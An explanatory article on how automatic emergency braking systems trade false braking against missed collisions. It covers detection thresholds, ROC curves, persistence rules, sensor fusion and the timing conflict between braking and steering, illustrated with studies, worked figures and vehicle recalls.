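# False-positive versus false-negative trade-offs in automated emergency braking

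## What does automatic emergency braking do, and what are its two errors?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a safety system that brakes a vehicle when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Research on AEB began in the 1990s, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some version of it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). This rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, created the US standard for AEB, FMVSS No. 127. NHTSA uses the name for three functions working together: a warning to the driver, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and extra brake force if the driver presses the pedal too lightly. Many heavy trucks also have AEB, and a self-driving car has to make the same kind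 of braking decision without a driver to fall back on.

The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is braking when no collision was going to happen. A false negative, or miss, is failing to brake, or braking too late, when a collision was going to happen. *Safety Systems May Cause 'Phantom Braking'* (Antich, 2023) quotes a Tesla owner's manual that lists "either no braking or inappropriate or untimely braking" as things an owner should expect occasionally. The errors are hard to reduce together because the system relies on the same few noisy measurements, taken over a second or two, to avoid both.

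### From sensor to brake

Most AEB systems combine radar and cameras, according to a modelling guide from MathWorks, an engineering software company. Radar measures distance and closing speed well, and the camera helps confirm that something is really there. Some automated vehicles add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a complete radar-and-camera system built on a golf cart. The software first takes the radar echoes from objects ahead of the cart and within 25 metres, merges neighbouring echoes that move at similar speeds, and treats the result as one candidate object. Radar also produces "ghosts", echoes that seem to come from a place where there is nothing, so the software tracks each candidate over time. It predicts where the candidate should appear next,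 corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and accepts the candidate only after three consecutive updates. Tracking removes most of the ghosts but adds a short delay, during which the vehicle keeps moving.

The software then works out where the tracked object should appear in the camera image, crops that patch and computes a score for it. Most systems of this type get the score from a neural network trained to recognise cars and people. Akula and colleagues use a much cruder measure, the share of pixels in the patch that lie on an edge, since an obstacle has more outlines than an empty road. With either method, the system treats the detection as a real object only if the score reaches a set value, called the confidence threshold. On the golf cart that value is 2.5 percent.

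A real object may pose no danger if it is beside the road, so the software has to predict where the vehicle is going. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar-based monitor for automated vehicles. The monitor receives the path the main driving computer has planned, calculates the strip of ground the car's body will sweep along it, and ignores every laser return outside that corridor. On a tight turn, a corridor that is too narrow leaves out an obstacle the car's outer edge will hit, while one that is too wide includes kerbs and parked cars. Pan and colleagues placed an obstacle at the outer edge of simulated turns and compared three corridor shapes. Only their curve-following version detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision. A parallelogram detected it too late, and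 a simpler strip often failed to detect it at all. An AEB system in an ordinary car has a harder task than this monitor because it has no planned path to use and must predict the driver's next move from speed and steering.

Their monitor also limits the delay that tracking causes. Normally it brakes only after an object has stayed in the danger zone for several scans. But if the object is already close and blocks enough of the corridor, the monitor brakes at once, before it has a reliable estimate of the object's motion. This exception is for objects that enter the corridor suddenly, when waiting for more scans would use up the stopping distance.

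The last step is to measure how urgent the threat is. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the seconds until impact if both parties keep their present speed and course. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary one 111 metres ahead has a TTC of 5 seconds. The official US track test begins to hold the car to a steady speed at that point, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation. The golf cart brakes when TTC falls below 3.5 seconds, if the camera score has passed and the object is between 3 and 25 metres away.

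TTC assumes that road users keep their speed and course, but the longer the time to impact, the more chance they have to change either. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of cars that communicate by radio at blind crossings, therefore sets two conditions for a first, gentler stage of braking. The distance to the predicted crash must be no more than the stopping distance, and TTC must be below a ceiling, for example 2 seconds. At high speed, gentle braking takes more than 2 seconds to stop the car, so the ceiling can delay this stage until it is too late to prevent the crash. The designers accept this because, without the ceiling, the car would brake for many situations that were about to resolve themselves.

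The system then responds in steps. Bosch's *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions*, a supplier's account of its own product, gives a typical order for speeds above 30 km/h: the system readies the brakes, warns the driver by sound or light, briefly jerks the brakes, and then brakes partially to gain time. If the driver presses the pedal, the system adds whatever force is lacking. Full automatic braking comes last, when the driver has done nothing and the system calculates that a collision is unavoidable. More false alarms are tolerable at the warning stage than at full braking, because a false warning only produces a sound or light.

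### Braking too late

In Bosch's sequence, full braking is designed to start when the crash can no longer be prevented. It still reduces the speed at which the car hits. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) uses the term "time-to-brake threshold" for the last moment at which braking can still avoid contact.

Even a small delay past the last safe moment to brake matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary one needs about 12 metres to stop if its brakes reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second (ignoring the time they need to build up pressure). If braking begins 8 metres out, only three tenths of a second too late, the car hits at roughly 29 km/h, with a third of its original kinetic energy. Late braking is therefore a partial miss, because the system fails to prevent the collision but makes it far less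 severe. The same braking event can be classified as a success or a failure, depending on the criterion. The US regulation defines AEB as a system that acts to "avoid or mitigate" a collision, which the system in this example does, but any contact is a failure in the regulation's track tests.

The study of real-world crashes lists several reasons why braking starts after the threshold. The other vehicle may be hidden or outside the sensors' field of view, or one of the vehicles may turn during the final approach. The software may also delay braking because the driver could still steer around the obstacle, or because TTC is still above its ceiling. Waiting for the driver to steer is a design choice rather than an equipment limit like a blocked view, and it accepts some late braking in exchange for fewer interventions that the driver would consider needless.

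### Counting the errors

To compare systems, engineers sort decisions into four groups. Akula and colleagues drew 320 camera patches from their drives, and one of them marked by hand whether each contained an obstacle. After they dropped three unclear cases, the golf cart's camera check produced these counts at its 2.5 percent threshold:

| | Obstacle present | No obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera check passed | 158 | 80 (false positives) |
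| Camera check failed | 1 (miss) | 78 |

Recall is the share of real hazards detected, here 158 of 159, or 99.4 percent. Precision is the share of detections that are real hazards, here 158 of 238, or 66 percent. The operating point is the pair of error rates at a given setting. On this sample, the check missed 0.6 percent of the obstacles and wrongly detected an obstacle in 51 percent of the patches without one. A higher threshold would move patches from the top row to the bottom, including some of the 80 false detections and some of the 158 correct ones. If the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold can remove only false detections.

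These figures describe only the camera check. An empty patch that passes it leads to braking only if a radar track also matches and the TTC condition is met. Half of the sample contained obstacles because the researchers selected it to cover the full range of scores. An ordinary drive is mostly empty road, so at the same two error rates, a far smaller share of detections would be real. Recall would not change, since it depends only on the patches that contain obstacles.

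Errors are harder to count in whole braking events than in patches. A person can look at a patch and see whether it contains an obstacle. Whether a braking event is a false positive depends on what would have happened without the braking, which nobody can observe once the car has braked. A driver who was about to brake anyway will remember a needless stop, even though the software, extrapolating from speed and course, had good grounds to expect a crash.

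### What drivers call phantom braking

Phantom braking is the everyday name for unexpected braking with no visible cause. Antich and much of the press link it to AEB, but drivers use the term for events that have little in common mechanically.

Sometimes the vehicle brakes for an object that is not there. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a self-driving car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone, which its driver blamed for the stops. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. Just before each stop, the part of their analysis that tracked "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. Truck drivers have also told NHTSA that shadows set off braking, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*.

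In other cases the object is real but poses no threat. The November 2026 recall in Land Line's headline is an example. Radar software in more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks could lose its settings and revert to a default radar position too far to the left, so that it treated stationary or slow objects in the left lane as being in the truck's way. Paccar, the manufacturer, estimates that the fault affects 0.1 percent of those trucks. Geometry can cause the same error in a system that has no fault. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated self-driving contest, describes an early setting that braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also braked in 29 of 46 sampled runs that needed no braking, mainly for cars parked at the kerb. The software draws a rectangle around each car it detects, and when it views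 a parked car at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners extend beyond the wheels and into the planned path. The software has detected the parked car correctly, so a stricter confidence threshold would do little to help, and the remedy lies in the path prediction instead.

Systems other than AEB can also slow the car unexpectedly. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead, uses the same brakes, as do more advanced functions that also steer. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, one driver described an "automatic emergency brake" that slowed the car from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather, with other cars behind it, and also called it phantom braking. The two are easy to confuse from the driver's seat. One clue is that AEB on these cars sounds and displays a collision warning when it activates,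 according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation of Tesla's phantom braking and treats it as separate from AEB. Complaints about cruise control can't show where an AEB threshold is set, and a count that includes them will overstate AEB's false positives.

Some cases fit none of these descriptions neatly. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the US because their AEB could brake for traffic ahead earlier than drivers expected. The vehicle ahead was real and in the way, but Hyundai and its customers disagreed about when the car should brake. Hyundai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), attributes the early braking to "conservatively tuned" camera software. The remedy is to tune the software closer to what drivers expect.

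### What each error costs

A needless stop usually just startles the occupants and annoys the driver behind, but it can cause a rear-end crash because the following driver has no reason to expect it. Hyundai had received 376 reports about the early braking by late April 2026, of which four described a rear-end crash, with four alleged injuries. The risk may be greater with heavy trucks. Land Line mentions a fatal crash among the reports NHTSA reviewed in its investigation of false braking on Freightliner and Western Star trucks. Needless braking can also lead drivers to stop using the system. The Tesla driver on the interstate stopped using the driving function for about a month, and other users in the study said they switched theirs off after harsh braking. A driver who switches off AEB, where the car allows it, will get no automatic braking when a real hazard appears.

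After a miss, the crash happens as it would have without the system. NHTSA counted 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries in US rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and 6,272 pedestrian deaths in crashes of all kinds. It expects the performance required by its 2024 standard to save at least 362 lives a year. A single miss can do far more harm than a typical needless stop, but a car passes many parked cars, shadows and slowing vehicles for each collision that is about to happen, and any of them could trigger needless braking.

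## How do detection thresholds trade one error for the other?

Any confidence threshold will cause some errors, because the scores of real hazards and harmless objects overlap. They overlap because the software measures something that usually accompanies a hazard. The golf cart built by Akula and colleagues measures the density of edges in a camera patch. A motorcyclist 8.7 metres away scored 20.5 percent and a pedestrian at 8.1 metres scored 19 percent, far above the 2.5 percent threshold. A sheet of corrugated metal scored 0.3 percent and a building front in near-darkness 0.7 percent, so both failed the check, although both are solid. An empty patch of road can pass if street lights or reflections add enough edges.

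Radar has the same problem with different objects. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that radar's beam covers only a small vertical angle and that it has trouble with structures above the road, such as bridges and sign gantries. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner et al., 2021) describes echoes that reach the sensor indirectly, for example after bouncing off a guard rail or the underside of a truck, and so appear to come from an empty spot. A stationary car under a bridge and the bridge alone can produce similar measurements. A threshold low enough to accept every such car will also accept some bridges, so some systems discard all radar returns from stationary objects.

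### The ROC curve

Akula and colleagues tested six thresholds on their 317 labelled camera patches, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. The counts below are calculated from the recall and precision they published for each threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of empty patches that the check wrongly accepts.

| Threshold | Obstacles detected (of 159) | Recall | False detections (of 158) | False-positive rate | Precision |
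|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 159 | 100% | 143 | 91% | 52.6% |
| 2.5% (deployed) | 158 | 99.4% | 80 | 51% | 66.4% |
| 5% | 131 | 82.4% | 27 | 17% | 82.9% |
| 8% | 130 | 81.8% | 24 | 15% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 125 | 78.6% | 24 | 15% | 83.9% |
| 15% | 74 | 46.5% | 5 | 3% | 93.7% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these results with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. The name comes from radar signal detection, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A threshold of zero accepts everything and gives the top right corner, while a threshold above every score accepts nothing and gives the bottom left. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner, and random guessing produces a diagonal line. The area under the curve measures how well the scores separate the two groups,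 from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The golf cart's camera check has an area of 0.898, so a randomly chosen obstacle patch outscores a randomly chosen empty one about 90 percent of the time.

The number of obstacles missed for each false detection avoided changes as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 percent removed 63 false detections and added one missed obstacle. The next step, to 5 percent, removed 53 more false detections but added 27 missed obstacles. Going from 8 to 10 percent added five missed obstacles and removed no false detections, so 10 percent was a worse choice than 8 percent on this sample.

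The 8 percent threshold gives the largest gap between recall and the false-positive rate, 67 percentage points against 49 at the deployed threshold of 2.5 percent. This gap, known as Youden's index, treats a percentage point of missed obstacles as exactly as bad as a percentage point of false detections. Akula and colleagues leave it to the operator to decide whether the 18 points of recall lost at 8 percent would be acceptable, but they deployed 2.5 percent, which they label safe for AEB. Production systems have often favored fewer false positives instead. *Vision Zero* (2019), which proposes a gentler alternative to AEB, describes ordinary AEB as tuned for an extremely small rate of false positives, which means more misses, because a sudden hard stop is frightening and may cause a rear-end crash. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which the curve doesn't measure.

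Because Akula and colleagues chose the patches to cover the full range of scores, the sample includes many empty patches with middling scores. These may be rare on an ordinary road, so the false-positive rate in normal driving could be well below 51 percent. But real obstacles are rare, which lowers precision, and *Mathematics of Data Science* warns that an ROC curve can mislead when one group is much smaller than the other. If only one patch in a hundred contained an obstacle and the error rates stayed the same, the curve would not change, but about 2 percent of detections would be real at the deployed threshold and 5 percent at the balanced one.

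Akula and colleagues also tested the whole braking system, at 20 to 30 km/h in the staged runs. The cart braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat and in all three without one. The researchers expect an 8 percent threshold to reduce such needless braking substantially, but there is reason to doubt this because most of the objects in the three sessions without a threat were real and stood near the cart, outside its path. The camera check only confirms that something is there, so a real object with plenty of edges would pass at 8 percent too.

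The cart also braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving. A manual review found a real obstacle in the cart's path each time, but some of those stops may still have been unnecessary, because an obstacle in the path does not mean that a collision was about to happen.

### A threshold tuned in daylight

At the deployed threshold, precision was 77 to 78 percent by day and 26.9 percent in the evening, when recall was 100 percent. Akula and colleagues attribute the fall in precision to extra edges from street lighting and reflective surfaces, and suggest that a fixed threshold may not suit all lighting.

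Their figures suggest that precision fell instead because obstacles made up 15 percent of the evening sample, compared with 64 percent of the daytime one. Only one set of counts fits those figures: the 92 evening patches included 14 obstacles, and the check wrongly accepted 38 of the 78 empty ones. That is a false-positive rate of 49 percent, slightly lower than the daytime rate of 53 percent, but with so few obstacles in the sample, false detections still outnumbered correct ones.

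An engineer who tuned this check in daylight would expect about three in four detections to be real. In the evening, only about one in four would be, without either error rate getting worse. Precision measured in one setting therefore doesn't hold in another where hazards are rarer. The perfect evening recall is also weak evidence, because with only 14 obstacles, a check that missed nearly one in five would still have a 5 percent chance of catching them all.

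In other cases the error rates themselves change. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, set thresholds for neural networks that find cars in lidar data, then applied the same thresholds under different conditions. They measured the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. A detection could be wrong because no car was there or because the box around a real car was badly placed.

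The results in rain resembled the golf cart's results in the evening. At one threshold, 17 percent of accepted detections were wrong in rain, compared with 9 percent in clear weather. Yet the operating point on the ROC curve hardly moved, and the area under the curve was, if anything, slightly larger in rain. The network had produced more wrong detections before the threshold was applied, and they were spread differently across frames. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have been the cause.

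Distance reduced performance more. On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the area under the curve fell from 0.915 for nearby cars to 0.845 for distant ones, and changing the threshold would not restore the lost separation. Patel and Jung had a different problem when they applied a threshold tuned on one set of recordings to another set with its own trained detector, because the two detectors' scores were on different scales. The threshold accepted 8 percent of wrong detections in the first set and about 25 percent in the second, even though the second detector separated right from wrong detections better. Choosing a new threshold for the second detector would correct the mismatch.

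These comparisons count each frame as separate evidence, although neighbouring frames show the same cars and the same road. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to establish that any transferred threshold failed. By their formula, a tester needs about 300 independent recordings to show that the share of wrong detections is below 1 percent, even if none contains an error. One of their two datasets had 24 usable rain scenes, and the other had none. A manufacturer that wants to prove that a daytime threshold also works in rain or darkness needs far more recordings of each condition.

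Bad weather can also push the scores of real objects below a fixed threshold. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) kept a traffic-sign detector at a threshold of 0.5. It missed 25 percent of signs in normal images, 50 percent with artificial rain and 60 percent with artificial fog. To bring the miss rate back to 25 percent in rain or fog, they would have had to accept every candidate the detector proposed. The detector is old and it detects signs rather than obstacles, but AEB that uses one threshold in all weather faces the same risk.

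### Waiting for another frame

A persistence rule accepts an object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. The golf cart waits for three radar updates. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, the simulated contest entry, needs at least six camera samples at ten frames per second before it can estimate closing speed.

A system that must detect an object in *k* consecutive frames, at *f* frames per second, confirms it (*k* − 1)/*f* seconds after the first detection. At ten frames per second, three frames take 0.2 seconds and six take 0.5 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds and 6.9 metres in 0.5 seconds, and at 100 km/h it covers twice as much. Suppose a car at 50 km/h first detects a stationary vehicle at the last moment when braking at 8 m/s² could still prevent contact. Waiting 0.2 seconds for two more frames would result in an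 impact at about 24 km/h.

In return, the rule removes most random noise. Suppose a patch of clutter triggers a detection in 10 percent of frames and a real object in 90 percent, with every frame independent. The chance of a detection in all of any three frames is then 0.1 percent for the clutter and 73 percent for the object. Because one missed frame breaks the sequence, some systems use a looser rule. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) describes one that requires *M* detections in *N* frames. Requiring three in five raises the chance to 99 percent for the object and 0.9 percent for the clutter, but confirmation may take two frames longer.

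The independence assumption is often wrong for clutter. Kopp and colleagues single out false echoes that recur at similar places in consecutive measurements as especially troublesome, and long objects such as guard rails and concrete barriers can produce them over several time steps. A bridge also remains in place from one frame to the next. Persistence rules therefore work well against flickering noise but badly against the fixed structures that cause much of radar's false braking, and they delay the response to every real hazard.

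The delay can occur twice if a real object briefly vanishes from the sensor data. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The car crashed in 27.3 percent of the highway runs. The contest entry had a similar failure without any attack in one run, when the estimated distance to an obstacle jumped, the software restarted the obstacle's track, and braking began only about half a second before impact.

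### A complete braking rule in simulation

Pan and colleagues built a corridor monitor that combines persistence with measures of closeness and urgency. They tested the whole decision in two campaigns of 200,000 simulated encounters each. The car drove at 3 to 30 km/h and received ten lidar scans per second, with random errors in the measured distances and speeds.

In one campaign, a pedestrian-sized target crossed the car's path. To label each encounter, Pan and colleagues first ran it with no braking. If the car hit the target, they reran the encounter with a reference driver that braked at the first scan in which the target overlapped the corridor. If the reference driver also crashed, they classed the collision as unavoidable and left it out of the recall figure. That removed 93,840 encounters and left 34,663 avoidable collisions and 71,497 encounters without a collision.

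The monitor commanded braking in 26,276 of the avoidable collisions, a recall of 75.8 percent. It braked needlessly in 799 of the harmless encounters, a false-positive rate of 1.12 percent. The monitor is a backup to the main driving computer, which should already have dealt with any pedestrian it could see in time, so Pan and colleagues set the persistence rules to keep needless emergency stops rare.

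The persistence rules also explain many of the misses. During the first few scans, the monitor can brake for anything close and in the way. After three scans it has a stable track and switches to a stricter rule, which requires several urgent scans in a row. A narrow pedestrian meets that rule only when the gap is already small.

Recall here counts braking commands, and a command does not guarantee that the car avoids the pedestrian. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the impact in the run without braking, and only 0.048 seconds before full braking had to begin to prevent a collision. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so many of the 26,276 commands probably reduced the speed of the impact without preventing it, unless the pedestrian had time to step clear.

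In this campaign, 97 percent of the monitor's stops were correct, but a third of the cases used to calculate that figure were avoidable collisions. If one crossing in a thousand led to an avoidable collision, the same two error rates would produce about 15 needless stops for each justified one.

The other campaign put a braking car ahead of the test vehicle, with a stable track from the start. The monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, about 0.05 percent. It braked in four of the 18 harmless encounters, a false-positive rate of 22 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 and 48 percent. Because nearly every encounter was dangerous, the campaign shows that the rule rarely overlooks a tracked car but very little about how often it would brake unnecessarily in traffic. The same software with the same settings missed one avoidable collision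 in four in one campaign and one in about 1,900 in the other, so an operating point describes a system in a particular mix of situations.

### When two sensors disagree

With two sensors, a designer has to decide whether the car should brake when only one of them detects something. Requiring both to agree reduces false positives but adds misses, while acting on either one does the reverse.

Suppose that each sensor misses 10 percent of hazards and falsely detects a hazard in 5 percent of harmless situations. Suppose also that the sensors err independently, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

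| Rule | Hazards missed | Harmless situations that trigger braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 5% |
| Brake only if both detect | 19% | 0.25% |
| Brake if either detects | 1% | 9.75% |

Under the agreement rule, the system detects a hazard only if both sensors do, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases. Under the either-sensor rule, it misses a hazard only if both sensors do, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. With the same hardware, the either-sensor rule produces 39 times as many false stops as the agreement rule.

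This result depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that each sensor still misses 10 percent of hazards overall, but that dense fog blinds both in 4 percent of cases. If the remaining misses are independent, the either-sensor rule misses 4.4 percent instead of 1 percent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for building two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, so that each can drive the car alone and their failures are as independent as possible. Complete independence is hard to achieve because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out. The effects differ, however, and the camera may miss a real object while the lidar detects a false one in the droplets. In such weather, a rule that requires both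 sensors to agree still misses what the camera misses, and a rule that accepts either sensor still responds to the lidar's false detections.

The golf cart uses an agreement rule, since the camera only examines places where the radar has already found something. The 99.4 percent recall therefore excludes every obstacle the radar missed. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes how agreement failed in a simulation of Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The radar detected a cyclist 2.9 metres ahead and put the distance at 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was only 13.5 percent. The software required more than 50 percent except at low speed and close range, so it reported nothing ahead, and the car hit the cyclist.

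*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* describes the opposite case. In its simulation, jamming hid a pedestrian from the radar until the car had almost reached them. The car braked too late with radar alone, but stopped safely when it used the camera's detections as well as the radar's.

Designers of driverless freight trains have gone further in accepting false alarms to avoid missing obstacles. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes a system that brakes the train as soon as its three detectors disagree. Each detector misses at most 0.5 percent of obstacles under the study's assumptions, so if their errors are independent, all three miss the same obstacle at most about once in eight million cases. However, a false alarm from any one detector also stops the train. A car that braked at every disagreement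 between its sensors would risk being hit by traffic close behind it.

A second sensor can also add errors if it is much less accurate than the first. *LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion* (2018) measured how well an industrial vehicle detected marker beacons. The camera alone found 97.6 percent of them with no false positives. Lidar alone found 93.9 percent with a false-positive rate of 27 percent. Together they still found 97.6 percent, but with a false-positive rate of 6.69 percent.

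### A new threshold or better sensing

Changing the threshold moves a system along its ROC curve, so one error falls and the other usually rises. A sharper camera, a better-trained network or a more accurate prediction of the car's path can raise the whole curve, which lets the designer reduce one error without increasing the other, or reduce both. Requiring a detection to persist over several frames or adding a second sensor can also raise the curve, because each adds information, though waiting for more frames uses up braking time.

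*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* kept the detector's confidence threshold at 50 percent and varied the rules applied after detection, which set the corridor width, the deceleration that triggers braking, the safety gap and the number of samples. It tested these settings on replays of 41 runs with frontal collisions and 62 without incident. The loosest setting braked at least a second before impact in 36 of the collisions, but also braked in 38 of the harmless runs. The strictest braked that early in 24 collisions and braked in 15 harmless runs. The deployed setting was in between, at 29 collisions and 19 harmless runs. Tightening the rules therefore reduced false braking but missed more collisions, as raising a confidence threshold does. Of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in one round of driving tests, six involved obstacles about 2 metres off to the side, which entered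 the narrowed corridor too late or never.

In another pair of settings, one did better than the other on both kinds of error. To keep the rectangles around parked cars out of the planned path, the designers tried ignoring the outer 15 percent at each end of the lower edge. With that correction and earlier braking, the system caught 32 collisions and braked in 22 harmless runs. An uncorrected setting that braked later caught 28 and braked in 24. Locating the parked cars more accurately seems to have offset the false alarms that earlier braking would otherwise have added. The differences are only a few runs, though, and the designers tuned the rules on the same scenes.

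Akula and colleagues did not run a neural network on their 317 patches, so nobody knows how many of the 80 false detections a better score would have removed without losing another obstacle. A manufacturer that reports fewer false stops after a software update may have improved its sensing, or may only have raised a threshold and accepted more misses. The retuned camera software in Hyundai's 2026 recall could have done either, and fewer complaints would not show which. To tell the difference, an engineer has to measure both errors before and after the change.

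## Why does preventing high-speed crashes mean more needless braking?

Better sensing can't remove every needless stop, because no sensor measures what the driver is about to do. A driver approaching a stopped car may intend to steer around it. At town speeds the system can wait until a swerve is no longer possible and still stop in time. At higher speeds it has to brake while the driver could still swerve, so it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to steer clear.

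### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and its brakes produce a constant deceleration *a*. The car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the TTC at which the car has to start braking, *v*/(2*a*). With a deceleration of 9 m/s², which requires good tyres and a dry road, this is about 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.5 seconds at 100 km/h.

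To steer past the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by a distance *y* before it gets there. With a constant sideways acceleration *a*_lat, it moves ½ × *a*_lat × *t*² in *t* seconds, so the swerve takes √(2*y*/*a*_lat) seconds. Moving 2 metres sideways at 7 m/s² takes about 0.76 seconds. This time doesn't depend on the car's forward speed, although a faster car covers more road during the swerve.

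*Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (Khayyat, Arrigoni and Cheli, 2021) gives both formulas in a review of AEB designs and calls the two moments the last point to brake and the last point to steer. With the values above, the two moments coincide at 13.6 m/s (49 km/h).

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if the car brakes only once steering is too late |
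|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.62 s before impact | 0.76 s before impact | no impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.76 s | 7 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s | 0.76 s | 50 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.76 s | 71 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 2.01 s | 0.76 s | 103 km/h |

At 40 km/h the system can wait until 0.62 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to swerve. At 100 km/h it has to brake when the obstacle is 43 metres away, and the driver could still steer clear for almost 0.8 seconds after that. Some drivers would have done so, and for them the braking is a false positive even if the sensors measured everything correctly.

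In *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal highway research institute, Seiniger (2021) considers an intervention safe once the driver can no longer avoid the crash by steering. He concludes that regulators can require braking only after that point, because the system can't reliably determine the driver's intentions and usually has incomplete information about the scene. If a barrier or oncoming traffic blocks the way around the obstacle, the system could brake earlier without interrupting an evasive maneuver, but it would have to detect the blockage too.

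Drivers are also more likely to swerve at the speeds where the conflict arises. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a computer model of drivers with published data on how people respond to hazards. As in those data, the model brakes at lower speeds and swerves, with or without braking, at higher speeds. It is also more likely to swerve when little time is left.

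None of this shows what share of early interventions would be needless, which depends on how many drivers wait until the last second and a half to swerve. An attentive driver on an open road will usually have changed lanes well before then, but a system that avoids every crash at 100 km/h will still brake needlessly for some drivers who swerve late. NHTSA lets manufacturers decide when the system brakes, but FMVSS No. 127 allows no contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph). The head of the main US carmakers' association, quoted by 6th Gear Automotive, fears this requirement will replace front-end crashes with rear-end ones.

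### What the two formulas leave out

Real brakes take time to reach full force. Khayyat and colleagues cite a longer formula for stopping distance in which the deceleration builds up at a steady rate. This build-up moves the last moment to brake, measured in TTC, earlier by about half the time it takes. For a car at 120 km/h, *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) also cites 0.17 seconds to sense that braking is necessary and 0.2 seconds for the braking system to act. Adding both delays to the figure for 100 km/h would give 1.9 seconds instead of 1.5. Steering also has delays, so the speed at which the last moments to brake and to steer coincide shifts by less than these figures suggest.

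A wet road makes the conflict worse. The time needed to brake is inversely proportional to the tyres' grip, but the time needed to steer is inversely proportional only to its square root. With half the grip, a car at 100 km/h has to start braking 3.1 seconds before impact, but the driver can still swerve until 1.1 seconds before. The last moments to brake and to swerve now coincide at 35 km/h, so the conflict begins at town speeds. A system that assumes the wrong grip will brake too late on a wet road or much too early on a dry one.

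The calculation also assumes a sharp swerve. Seiniger puts the last moment to steer at roughly 1 second before impact for cars, which corresponds to moving 2 metres sideways at 4 m/s². With that value, the last moments to steer and to brake coincide at 65 km/h. For trucks he gives about 2 seconds, because they take longer to move aside. A truck travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at 5.6 m/s² must also start braking 2 seconds before impact. This fits a remark by Germany's expert, in notes from a UN working group on truck braking published by GlobalAutoRegs, that the last points to steer and to brake usually coincide. On this measure, automatic braking can start about a second earlier in a truck than in a car without interrupting a swerve that could have worked.

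If the obstacle is moving away at a steady speed, the closing speed replaces *v* in the braking formula. A car at 100 km/h approaching a truck at 60 km/h must brake at the latest 0.62 seconds before it would hit, the same as a car at 40 km/h approaching a parked truck. The conflict is therefore greatest with stationary or very slow traffic on fast roads, such as the end of a queue.

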